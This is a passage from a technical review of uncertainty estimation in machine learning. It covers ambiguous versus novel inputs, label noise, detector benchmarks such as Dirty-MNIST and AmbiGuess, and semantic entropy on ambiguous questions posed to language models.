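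Some recorded errors are out of reach even for these better scores. Suppose annotators who sort digits into 4s and 9s hit the wrong key with probability ρ, whatever the digit looks like. The probability that the record has label y for image x is then

$$\tilde P(y \mid x) = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,P(y \mid x)$$

As long as ρ is below one half, this changes neither the more probable class for any image nor the order of the images from clearest to most ambiguous. A classifier that fitted such labels faithfully would be less confident throughout, and someone who knew which digits were clear could infer the overall rate of slips from its confidence on those digits.

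No score computed from x can help identify which labels are wrong, because the slip does not depend on x. The share of slips is ρ among images with high and low scores alike, so the AUROC for picking out mislabelled images is exactly 0.5. This holds for distance, density, softmax confidence, the trust score and the disagreement between several networks, and it would hold even for a score computed from the true P(y|x).

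Labelling errors in the test data also make good detectors look bad. Suppose a classifier makes 100 real mistakes on 10,000 test digits, and annotators have mislabelled 3% of the digits at random. Of the 9,900 right answers, 297 now count as errors, and 3 of the real mistakes count as right because the wrong label happens to match the wrong answer. The test counts 394 errors, three quarters of them caused by the annotators. A perfect detector that flagged only the 100 real mistakes would have an AUROC of just 0.62 on these labels.

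The proof assumes that the rate is constant. If an annotator misreads every continental 1 as a 7, the errors are concentrated on one shape of digit, which a score computed from the input can in principle identify. The proof also covers only scores that ignore the recorded label. The probability that a model assigns to the recorded label depends on that label, and it will often be very low for a clearly written 7 recorded as a 1, which makes it useful for cleaning a data set. It cannot help a classifier decide whether to answer, because a new input has no recorded label yet.

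## Experiments with image and text classifiers

The theory does not determine where ambiguous inputs fall in a trained network's feature space, and ordinary test sets contain too few of them to measure this. Two groups of researchers therefore created ambiguous digits.

### Dirty-MNIST

Mukhoti and colleagues used an autoencoder to compress pairs of MNIST digits into short codes, then mixed the two codes and decoded the result to get shapes between two digits, such as a 4 and a 9. A group of ordinary MNIST classifiers supplied the labels. Each image got several labels, drawn at random according to the group's probabilities, so if the group rated a shape 60% likely to be a 4, each of its labels had a 60% chance of being 4. The researchers used the classifiers' disagreement to filter out junk images. They combined the remaining 60,000 training and 10,000 test images with equal numbers of ordinary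 digits to make Dirty-MNIST.

They then trained three networks on it and tested them on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In the network with the restricted weights described earlier, feature density separated clothing from digits almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but the densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlapped. Softmax entropy was low for clear digits and high for ambiguous ones, but it could take almost any value for clothing, and its AUROC for detecting clothing was only 0.83.

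The near-perfect figure depends on the network and on how strange the novel images are. In the two networks without the restriction, density reached only 0.71 and 0.89, while softmax entropy stayed at 0.84 in both. Mukhoti and colleagues also tried a deliberately difficult collection of photographs of objects from classes the classifier had never seen. With a standard network, density scored 0.59 on these and softmax entropy scored 0.51. So the experiment supports using density for novelty and entropy for ambiguity, but it does not show that density finds every novel input.

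They also trained the same kind of network on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST. With more training data, the average density of the test images rose enormously, but their average softmax entropy showed no downward trend, going from 0.74 to 0.66 to 0.83. The extra data made the ambiguous digits familiar without making them less ambiguous, an empirical counterpart to Cover and Hart's result for unlimited data.

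The distinction matters when a developer must choose which images to have labelled. Mukhoti and colleagues prepared a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, started from 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added labels for the five images with the highest uncertainty. Choosing by low density gave a classifier with 70% accuracy after 240 labels. Choosing by softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%, because it kept selecting ambiguous digits, from which the network learned little. With only clear digits in the pool, both methods reached 90% accuracy, density after 160 labels and entropy after 245.

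### AmbiGuess and sixteen detectors

Weiss and colleagues object that uncertainty scores helped select the images in Dirty-MNIST, which could make a later test too easy or too hard for scores of the same kind. They also found that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous images had unambiguous labels. Their generator, AmbiGuess, uses neither a classifier nor an uncertainty score.

AmbiGuess trains autoencoders on one pair of classes at a time. A second network, the discriminator, pushes the codes of the two classes into two clusters with a nearly empty strip between them. Decoding a point from the strip gives a blend of the two classes. AmbiGuess uses only two classes at a time because in an autoencoder trained on all ten digits, the path from the 0s to the 7s may pass through the 4s. The discriminator also estimates how strongly each point belongs to each class, which gives the blend its soft label.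 Weiss and colleagues trained 900 autoencoders per collection, 20 for each of the 45 pairs of classes, and discarded those that failed basic checks.

The test set contains only blends whose two class probabilities differ by no more than 0.25. The more probable class therefore has a probability of at most 0.625, so if the soft labels are right, even a perfect classifier would be correct on only 50% to 62.5% of these images. Averaged over four architectures, the classifiers were correct on 53% of the blended digits and 51% of the blended clothes. The recorded class was among the top two guesses for 98% of the digits and 94% of the clothes, so the classifiers usually identified the two blended classes.

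They had made the blends familiar by adding 20,000 similar ones to the training data. This hardly affected ordinary digits, on which accuracy was 97.0% with the blends and 97.4% without them. They then tested how well 16 detectors could tell ordinary test images from four kinds of hard input:

- ambiguous blends
- adversarial images, whose pixels an algorithm has altered slightly to make the classifier fail
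- corrupted images
- invalid images, meaning clothes shown to a digit classifier or digits shown to a clothing classifier

Eleven of the detectors use softmax outputs from one network, from one network run repeatedly with random parts switched off, or from an ensemble of 20 networks. Another, Dissector, trains small classifiers on the network's inner layers and checks whether they support the final answer. Another uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The remaining three are "surprise" scores, which compare the network's internal activations with those of the training images. LSA estimates the density of the activations within the predicted class, MDSA takes the Mahalanobis distance to that class, and DSA divides one distance by another. The table gives the AUROC of seven detectors.

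| Detector | Digits: ambiguous | Digits: adversarial | Digits: corrupted | Digits: invalid | Clothes: ambiguous | Clothes: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.84 | not tested | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| DSA (distance ratio) | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
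| MDSA (Mahalanobis) | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| LSA (density) | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Softmax confidence was excellent at detecting ambiguous digits but mediocre at everything else. The Mahalanobis score was excellent at detecting images of clothes among digits, but did worse than guessing on ambiguous digits. None of the detectors that Weiss and colleagues tested on all four kinds of hard input reached 0.80 on every kind. They conclude that a system that must catch all four needs more than one detector.

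In principle, an ensemble's mutual information should stay low on ambiguous inputs, because well-trained networks should all split their predictions evenly between a blend's classes. Its score of 0.84 on digits shows that the 20 networks disagreed about blends much more than about ordinary digits, which fits the earlier finding that the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" terms are hard to separate. The autoencoder found clothes among digits perfectly but did no better than chance at finding digits among clothes. Weiss and colleagues suggest that a network that has learned to rebuild detailed pictures can also rebuild simple ones. Softmax confidence may have scored 0.79 on adversarial digits because the attacks were weak. An attack that stops as soon as the classifier errs leaves the confidence low, whereas a stronger one could push it close to 100%.

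### Why some values fall below one half

A score unaffected by ambiguity would have an AUROC of 0.5. LSA's was 0.17, which means that the ambiguous, blended digits scored as more typical of the training data than real handwritten digits in 83% of pairs.

One likely cause is that the researchers filled the region between the classes by adding thousands of blends to the training data. This would recreate the example of the two overlapping bell curves, where density was highest exactly where the labels were least certain. Another likely cause is that a decoder produces smoother and more uniform shapes than people do, so the blends' features may lie closer together than those of handwritten digits. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. The distinction matters because crowding between classes could occur in any data set with much natural overlap, while smoothness is a by-product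 of the generator.

Reversing the score to flag the least surprising images would not solve the problem. LSA's AUROC on ambiguous digits would rise to 0.83, but its AUROC for finding clothes among digits would fall from 0.77 to 0.23.

DSA is the puzzling case, because it does compare one class with another. If a is the training activation of the predicted class nearest to the input x, and b is the training activation of any other class nearest to a, then

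$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert x - a \rVert}{\lVert a - b \rVert}$$

where x, a and b stand for activations. The denominator should be small where two classes meet, which should make the score large for ambiguous inputs. But adding blends to the training data also brings a closer to x. If an ordinary digit lies 2 units from its neighbour and that neighbour lies 20 units from the next class, the score is 0.1. For a blend with distances of 0.2 and 2, it is 0.1 again. The denominator also starts from a rather than from x, so it does not measure how close the input itself is to the other class, which the trust score does.

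This explanation must be incomplete. If the two classes were thoroughly mixed around the blends, both distances would be about equal and the score would be near 1, well above the score of a clear digit. The observed scores of 0.48 on digits and 0.31 on clothes suggest that the network kept training blends with different labels somewhat apart, or that distances in so many dimensions differ too little for the ratio to be useful.

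Chance is not a plausible explanation for any of these results. Weiss and colleagues trained each of the four architectures five times, and the AUROC of a given detector on a given test had an average standard deviation of only 0.015 across runs.

### How far the results carry

The blends were familiar only because the researchers put similar ones in the training data. When they trained classifiers on ordinary digits alone and tested them on the same blends, accuracy was 42% instead of 53%, and the recorded class was among the top two guesses only 64% of the time instead of 98%. If the blends had only been ambiguous, the top two guesses would still have included the recorded class nearly every time. The blends were also novel to these classifiers, and a novelty score might well have flagged them. Weiss and colleagues ran the 16 detectors only on classifiers trained with blends, so the low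 values in the table apply to ambiguity that the training data contained.

Training data normally contains the same kinds of ambiguous inputs as later data when both come from the same source and nobody has removed the unclear cases. But blends made up a far larger share of this training set than ambiguous digits do of ordinary MNIST. If ambiguous inputs look typical because of crowding, a smaller share would produce a weaker effect. Values near 0.5 would then be more realistic than 0.17, but the score would still be useless for finding ambiguity.

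It is also uncertain whether people would find the blends ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues looked through 300 images from each collection and judged few of the digits to be bad. One bad digit was a plain 0 with a barely visible stroke inside, which was enough for the discriminator to give "1" a high probability. An image can't be truly ambiguous between most pairs of clothing classes, so many of the blended clothes are unrealistic overlays, such as a shoe on top of a bag. The researchers leave a study with human judges to future work. Without such a study, the digits are better evidence about ambiguity than the clothes, although the two sets of results agree.

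### Photographs with several valid labels

Li and colleagues used natural photographs to study the opposite mistake, in which a system takes a familiar but ambiguous image for a novel one. Their familiar images came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Many of these photographs show more than one object and so have several valid labels, but the data set records only one. Another research team had asked people which labels applied to each photograph, and Li and colleagues used the answers to identify the ambiguous images without using a model. Four classifiers trained on ImageNet, and a fifth network pretrained on far more data, made much less certain predictions for these images than for other familiar ones.

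The researchers then mixed the photographs that had several valid labels with photographs from outside the 1,000 classes. Scores based on softmax outputs ranked the novel image as more uncertain than the multi-label one only about 60% of the time. A system that sent uncertain images to a specialist in unknown objects would therefore also send many ordinary pictures, such as one of a desk with a laptop on it.

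The main objection to AmbiGuess does not apply to these photographs, because they are real rather than generated and people labelled them. But their ambiguity is of a different kind. Someone looking at the desk and the laptop can identify both objects, and the only doubt is which one the data set's single label refers to. A system that could give two answers would remove that doubt.

Confidence also fails on novel images that strongly resemble one class. Predictions for pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the 1,000 classes, were no more uncertain than those for familiar photographs. Across 14 classifiers, a threshold that let through 95% of the familiar images also let through more than 60% of the novel ones on average. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in text. They took a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, with 96% accuracy on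 its own data, and gave it sentence pairs from two other collections. At the same kind of threshold, over 90% of these pairs passed as familiar. But one of the collections uses exactly the same task with different sentences, so letting its pairs through is a mistake only if the model classifies them wrongly.

Distance was not a reliable alternative. Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. They also added the Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence. The sum did better than either score alone for some networks on texture images, but had no clear advantage on the two other sets of novel images.

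### Ambiguous and noisy text

In text classification, careful readers disagree about many cases, and researchers have put more hope in combining the two scores. In 2023, Artem Vazhentsev and colleagues proposed *hybrid uncertainty quantification* for such tasks. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, describe one version, which ranks the test texts by Mahalanobis distance and by the classifier's lack of confidence, then combines the two ranks. Using ranks avoids having to compare a distance with a probability. The weight given to each rank matters a good deal. With equal weights, a text that was both the least certain and the most familiar in its set would end up only in the middle of the combined ranking.

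A follow-up study in medicine found that the better score depends on the task. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, trained classifiers on doctors' notes and withheld predictions for up to half of the texts, starting with the most uncertain. They graded each score on a scale where 0 means no better than withholding predictions at random and 1 means withholding the wrong predictions first. The three tasks were to predict whether a hospital patient would die, to choose a diagnosis for an outpatient visit in a large European city, and to assign diagnostic codes to hospital records.

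| Score | Mortality | Outpatient diagnosis | Diagnostic codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Softmax confidence, averaged over repeated runs | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.23 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Feature density | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Robust density estimate (RDE) | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Hybrid of confidence and RDE | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Newer hybrid of confidence and Mahalanobis distance | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

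On the outpatient records, softmax confidence helped choose which diagnoses to withhold, while distance and density were useless. This may be because most errors came from familiar complaints that fit several diagnoses. The errors could also have come from familiar complaints with one clear diagnosis, which a distance score would miss just as easily. Vazhentsev and colleagues did not ask doctors how many diagnoses each note supported, so their results can't show which explanation is right. With the hybrid that uses RDE, declining the most uncertain 40% of visits raised accuracy on the rest by about 15 percentage points. The outpatient figures have no error margins, so the hybrid's lead of 0.03 over averaged confidence may be due to chance.

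The pattern did not hold elsewhere. Distance and confidence were about equally useful for mortality and for diagnostic codes. On two small collections of Russian texts used to detect anxiety, the Mahalanobis distance scored highest, at 0.11, while plain confidence scored 0.02 on one and −0.29 on the other. However, the results varied so much between runs that this is weak evidence for either score.

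Khallaf and Sharoff found stronger evidence for distance scores. They trained a multilingual model to tell simple sentences from complex ones in five languages and compared ten uncertainty scores on nine measures of quality. The Mahalanobis distance was the most consistent score when averaged over languages and measures. Softmax confidence was nearly as consistent and needed no extra computation. Withholding the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives both classes equal weight here, from 0.81 to 0.85.

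Two details of the study help reconcile this result with the outpatient records. The source texts were graded on a standard scale of language difficulty, and the researchers treated B1 and below as simple and C1 and C2 as complex. They left out B2, the grade in between, where readers would probably disagree most. They also found unusual texts among the classifier's most uncertain mistakes, such as long narratives with many clauses, heavy punctuation, or technical subjects missing from the training data. A novelty score should do well when the middle cases are gone and many of the remaining errors fall on unusual inputs.

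The distance score's advantage did not carry over to new sources. When Khallaf and Sharoff moved the classifier to encyclopaedia articles and simplified news, withholding answers by distance sometimes made the F1 score worse. Confidence averaged over repeated runs held up better. This is a problem for novelty scores, which are supposed to be most useful when the inputs change. A likely reason is that nearly every text from a new source looks unfamiliar, so distance no longer separates the classifier's errors from its correct answers.

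### Letting mistakes mark the ambiguous region

Geometry is more useful if the program learns where mistakes occur, as Heng and Soh's score suggested. Fan, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *GCUL*, applied this idea to about 106,000 short texts, each labelled with one of 11 emotions. The texts that a first classifier got wrong formed a compact, separate group in the network's features. The researchers therefore sorted the training texts into 12 clusters, starting one at the centre of the misclassified texts. They relabelled the texts in the cluster with the most mixed labels as "uncertain" and trained a new classifier with this twelfth class.

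The new classifier declined 8.5% of the test texts and was right on 95.0% of the rest, while the best ordinary classifier was right on 89.4% of all texts. If the two agreed on every text the new classifier answered, the ordinary one got around 70% of the declined texts wrong, so the new classifier was not declining texts at random. A text's position in feature space could be used to predict that the classifier was likely to be wrong, but only after the labels had been used to find the region where errors were common. Distance from the training data as a whole would not have predicted these errors, because the region contained many training texts.

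Nobody checked whether human readers also found these texts ambiguous, so the "uncertain" class may also contain mislabelled texts and clear, familiar texts that the classifier got wrong. On GoEmotions, another collection of texts labelled with emotions, none of the methods Fan and colleagues tried, including their own, brought a worthwhile gain. They had derived a condition for when their method should help, based on how far the group of mistakes lies from the ordinary classes and how widely it spreads. The condition correctly predicted the failure on GoEmotions. This check is useful because the method relies on mistakes gathering in one place, and there is no general reason to expect that.

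### Different scores for different decisions

The mixed results across tasks raise the question of which part of a model's uncertainty a developer should use. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that the answer depends on the decision, and support this with a proof and with experiments on images and tables of measurements. Their starting point is a set of candidate models, each giving a probability vector θ, with average θ̄. If an answer is simply right or wrong, the expected error of the averaged prediction splits into

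$$1-\max_k \bar\theta_k \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[1-\max_k\theta_k\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_k\theta_k-\theta_{\hat y}\big]$$

where ŷ is the top class of the average. This is the earlier division of error into ambiguity and avoidable error, with the candidate models standing in for the unknown truth.

Hofman and colleagues prove that the best way to rank inputs for abstention is by expected loss, which corresponds to the whole left-hand side. A digit with a 40% chance of error has the same expected loss whether its shape is unclear or the model is badly trained. A classifier that used only the epistemic part would answer on the nearly closed 4 whenever all the candidate models agreed that it was equally likely to be either of two digits. The proof assumes that the candidate models' probabilities are trustworthy, which is least likely to hold on novel inputs.

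Of the versions of the epistemic part tested, mutual information was best at detecting novel images. With an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it had an AUROC of 0.86 for photographs from a related collection with other classes, against 0.76 for the epistemic term in the formula above. The epistemic term in the formula was best for choosing which images to have labelled. It is zero whenever all the candidates have the same top class. Suppose one candidate gives a digit a 99% chance of being a 4 and another gives it 60%. They disagree, with mutual information of 0.21 bits, but a label would probably not change the predicted class. The money is better spent on labelling a digit that one candidate classifies as a 4 and another as a 9.

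### Noisy training labels

Labels from crowd workers or web pages are often wrong. In *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund tested 20 novelty detectors on image classifiers trained with such labels. The detectors were poor at separating novel images from familiar images that the classifier got wrong.

The usual way of reporting AUROC can hide this weakness. Suppose a detector ranks a novel image above a correctly classified familiar image 95% of the time, but above a misclassified one only half the time. If the classifier is right on 90% of familiar images, the overall AUROC is 0.905, which looks respectable. If wrong training labels reduce the classifier's accuracy to 60%, the overall AUROC drops to 0.77, even though the detector performs as well as before on each group. A single AUROC therefore partly measures the classifier's accuracy.

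Fan and colleagues tested their method on an artificial data set with five clear classes and one confused group. The method broke down as they increased the share of flipped labels and the random noise in the features together. The condition for a worthwhile gain was no longer met once about 21% of the labels were wrong. Because both kinds of noise increased, the experiment does not show how much damage the wrong labels did alone.

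Wrong labels can also cause errors at no distance from the training data. If annotators flip 3% of labels at random, the nearest-neighbour rule will copy a flipped label for 3% of clear digits, however close the neighbour is. A neural network smooths over many wrong labels, but a large one can memorise every training label, including the wrong ones, and still do well on ordinary test data. In *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a classifier that has memorised randomly flipped labels must be vulnerable to small changes in its inputs.

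If a small region of the input space contains 500 training examples of clearly written 7s, and 1% of all labels are wrong, the chance that at least one of the 500 is mislabelled is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A network that has memorised the wrong label gives a wrong answer at that point, so a small change to any other 7 in the region can produce an error. More training data adds more such points. A novelty score does not flag these errors because they occur at training examples.

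Sanyal and colleagues also found wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR. Networks trained to resist small input changes failed to fit some of them, as the theory suggests. Removing wrong labels was not enough to make ordinary networks resistant, so memorised labels are only one cause of their vulnerability. In *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (2022), Paleka and Sanyal extended the proof to any distribution of inputs. They also gave evidence that uniformly random label errors do more harm than the errors found in real data sets, presumably because human errors cluster on unclear images and rarely affect dense regions of clear ones.

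These proofs concern errors that someone could find by searching near an input. They do not imply a high error rate in normal use, because the pockets around memorised labels may be so small that ordinary inputs rarely fall into them. Khallaf and Sharoff report from a companion study of sentence difficulty that noisy labels can also lower ordinary accuracy, and that automatically detecting the noisy examples could recover some of the loss.

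## Experiments with language models and ambiguous questions

A language model writes its answers as free text, so it has no fixed list of classes to assign confidence to. Distance from the training data is also hard to measure, because the training text is enormous, developers seldom publish it, and it is unclear what to compare. For example, the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" may not resemble any sentence in the training text even though the answer appears there many times. Developers therefore mostly judge an answer from the model's own output.

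A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer, and a low value is a sign that the answer may be wrong. Other scores measure whether several answers to the same question agree. To compute *semantic entropy*, researchers group answers that mean the same, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", and take the entropy of the groups' probabilities. An ensemble score is the mutual information described earlier, computed across several models given the same question. Developers can also train a small network, called a *probe*, on the model's internal activations, or ask the model for a *stated confidence*, its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

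These scores are related to softmax entropy and do not measure novelty. Softmax entropy detected ambiguous digits almost perfectly in the AmbiGuess experiment, but these scores do much worse on ambiguous questions, and the reason depends on why a question has more than one answer.

### Two kinds of ambiguous question

The question "When did the team win the championship?" is *underspecified* because the user has one team and one championship in mind but doesn't identify them. A clarification would resolve it. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" is clear but has two right answers, so asking the user what they meant would not help.

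If an underspecified question has two equally likely readings with different answers, a model that picks one will be wrong half the time. On the question that accepts either faction as an answer, a model that names one is always right. Yet a well-informed model might split its answers evenly in both cases, giving an entropy of one bit each time.

The experiments repeatedly use three question datasets. TriviaQA contains quiz questions, each meant to have one right answer. MAQA contains questions that each have several right answers. AmbigQA is built from real search queries. Its annotators found more than half of the queries ambiguous, and for each ambiguous query they wrote out the different readings and an answer to each.

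### Why entropy works when there is one right answer

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why scores such as semantic entropy do well on quiz questions and badly on questions with several right answers. Let p\* be the true probabilities of the possible answers and p the model's probabilities. The cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over answers drawn from p\*, splits into two parts:

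$$\mathrm{CE}(p^*,p) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy H(p\*) is a property of the question and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The KL divergence represents epistemic uncertainty and is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones. A useful warning score should be high when the divergence is high.

When a question has one right answer y\*, H(p\*) is zero and the divergence is −log p(y\*). The model's entropy then has to track the divergence fairly well. If the model spreads its probability so widely that no answer gets more than 0.5, the right answer gets at most 0.5, so the divergence is at least one bit.

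Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can be confidently wrong. But a well-trained model cannot be confidently wrong often, since each such error adds a lot to its average loss. Suppose a model gives at least 95% to one answer on 80% of questions, and its average loss over all questions is 0.2 bits. The loss on a confident error is at least −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits, so at most 0.2/(4.3 × 0.8), or about 6%, of the confident answers can be wrong.

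Both arguments fail when a question has several right answers. In one question, Tomov and colleagues asked for the name of one princess in *Frozen*, and they estimated the true probabilities as 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. The table compares two models on this question and on a question where only the model's top answer is right.

| Model's probabilities | Entropy | Divergence if only the top answer is right | Divergence if the truth is 67% and 33% |
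|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.01 bits | 1.29 bits |
| 67% and 33% | 0.91 bits | 0.58 bits | 0 bits |

When a question has one right answer, the model with the higher entropy also has the higher divergence from the true distribution. If there are two right answers, the model with the higher entropy matches the true distribution exactly, but looks less reliable when judged by its entropy.

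No formula that uses only the model's probabilities can fix this. For any prediction p over K answers, the divergence is zero if the true distribution equals p. If instead the only right answer is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, that probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least log K. A score computed from p is the same in both cases. This argument resembles the earlier one about swapped labels.

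An ensemble has the same weakness. If three models are each certain of a different answer, the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model is as high as it can be. But if each answer has a one-in-three chance of being right, the average of the models' predictions is exactly correct.

### Near-random scores on questions with several answers

To test this on real models, Tomov and colleagues needed the true probability of each right answer, which no collection of questions recorded. They estimated these probabilities by counting how often each answer appeared with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia, and used a second model to check that the passage stated the fact. For a question about the components of the fire triangle, they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gave probabilities of 35%, 36% and 29%. They did this for 468 questions from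 MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each in a base version and in a version trained to follow instructions. For each score, they measured how often it correctly ranked two questions by divergence, so that 0.5 is guessing, as with AUROC. The results for the base version of Gemma are typical:

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
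| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Probe with two layers | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Mutual information of three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Across the six models and seven scores, no value exceeded 0.65 on MAQA or 0.67 on AmbigQA. Tomov and colleagues also sorted the questions by ambiguity and found that the scores did worse as the entropy of the true answers rose. On the most ambiguous questions, several scores ranked the models' errors backwards, as in the *Frozen* example.

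The scores became less useful on MAQA as models got larger. Semantic entropy reached 0.69 with Gemma 3 1B, 0.65 with the 4B version and 0.55 with the 12B version. Small models often had not learned any of the correct answers and produced arbitrary ones, so their high entropy indicated missing knowledge. The larger models had fewer such gaps, and more of their remaining entropy came from the ambiguity of the questions. After instruction training, the models gave the same answer every time to most questions, even ambiguous ones, so their entropy on those questions fell to zero.

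The study's weak point is that it treats an answer's frequency in Wikipedia as the correct probability for a model to give it. It is not obvious that a good model should match these frequencies, and Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach them with unlimited data. Counting in another large collection of text hardly changed the results, and counting in a third lowered some of them further. Agreement between collections shows that the counts are stable, but it does not show that a model should match them.

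The standard also counts some harmless behaviour as error. A model that always answers "Elsa" has a high divergence, yet a user who asked for one princess gets a right answer every time. These results therefore show that the scores do not measure how well a model represents the range of answers. Testing whether they can still identify wrong answers requires grading the answers themselves.

### The same question in three versions

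Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, graded answers as right or wrong and used three versions of each question to keep the subject matter constant. They started from 592 MAQA questions. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a version with a single right answer, a version that accepted any one of several answers, and an underspecified version that left out a key piece of information. In one underspecified version, "all three of those tournaments" replaced the names of three football cups. Graduate students checked every version and discarded a set if any version could not be fixed, which left 539 sets of three.

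GPT-5 had trouble writing good underspecified questions. The students had to edit 218 of them, compared with 67 of the single-answer questions and 48 of those with several answers. GPT-5 tended to remove either so much that only "Who said that?" remained or so little that a reader could guess the missing part.

The researchers put the questions to the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.3 70B, and to GPT-4.1. They rated 16 uncertainty scores on the scale used in the medical study above, where 0 means random withholding and 1 means perfect withholding. A response to an underspecified question counted as right only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. The table gives averages over the five models.

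| Score | Single-answer questions | Questions with several answers | Single-answer and underspecified questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

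*Semantic density* measures how much probability the model assigns to answers close in meaning to the one it gave. It performed best on single-answer questions but not in the other settings. All 16 scores performed worse whenever the researchers added a second source of uncertainty.

When a question had several right answers, the models looked more uncertain than they were. If a model divides its probability evenly among four right answers, each gets about 0.25, which is two bits of uncertainty (−log₂ 0.25). A model guessing blindly among four candidates gets the same score. Sampling does not help, because a model that gives a different right answer each time appears inconsistent.

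This effect was much stronger in large models. For Llama 3.3 70B, semantic entropy fell from 0.743 on single-answer questions to 0.237 on questions with several answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose slightly, from 0.611 to 0.640. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a small model may have learned only one of the right answers and keep repeating it, which would also fit the results for the different sizes of Gemma.

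When a question was underspecified, the models usually picked one reading and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than when they answered a clear question wrongly. Withholding the most uncertain answers would therefore remove wrong answers to clear questions first and let through many answers to underspecified ones.

GPT-4.1 answered 511 of the 539 single-answer questions correctly and never asked for clarification, so about 95% of its errors in the mixed set were answers to underspecified questions. The probability of the answer still separated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.73, so the model must have been somewhat less certain when part of the question was missing.

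AUROC also makes the overall decline look smaller. Averaged over the five models, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.79 on single-answer questions to 0.74 when underspecified ones were added, and to 0.72 on questions with several answers. All three values are clearly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Models asked for clarification between 0% and 3.5% of the time, but this is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. They were prompted to reply in one sentence and to provide only the answer, which discourages clarifying questions such as "Which tournaments?"

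Goloburda and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using only scores that need no access to token probabilities. The scores again performed worse when underspecified questions were added. The performance of *eccentricity*, which measures how widely the sampled answers scatter in meaning, fell from 0.745 to 0.435 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.583 to 0.250 for GPT-5.6. That of stated confidence fell less, from 0.625 to 0.577 and from 0.478 to 0.387, whereas for GPT-4.1 it had fallen from 0.855 to 0.305. Newer models may be better at reporting doubt that does not show in their sampled answers, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

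### Adding a signal for ambiguity

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested whether an error detector based on uncertainty does better when it also has information about whether a question is ambiguous. This information should help if uncertainty relates to errors differently on clear and ambiguous questions. The paper confirmed that error rates rose strongly with uncertainty on unambiguous questions but varied much less with it on ambiguous ones.

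They then trained two small error predictors, one for each kind of question, and combined them according to the estimated probability â that the question was ambiguous:

$$\text{predicted error} = (1-\hat a)\,E_{\text{clear}} + \hat a\,E_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

If â is 0.2, the output gives 80% weight to the predictor for clear questions and 20% to the predictor for ambiguous ones. A comparison version uses the true ambiguity label instead of â, so each question goes entirely to one predictor. The table shows results for Qwen3 14B on the same scale as before. "Iterative prompting" scores uncertainty by feeding the model's earlier answers back to it and measuring how much they change the next answer.

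| Questions and uncertainty score | No ambiguity signal | Estimated ambiguity | True ambiguity label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
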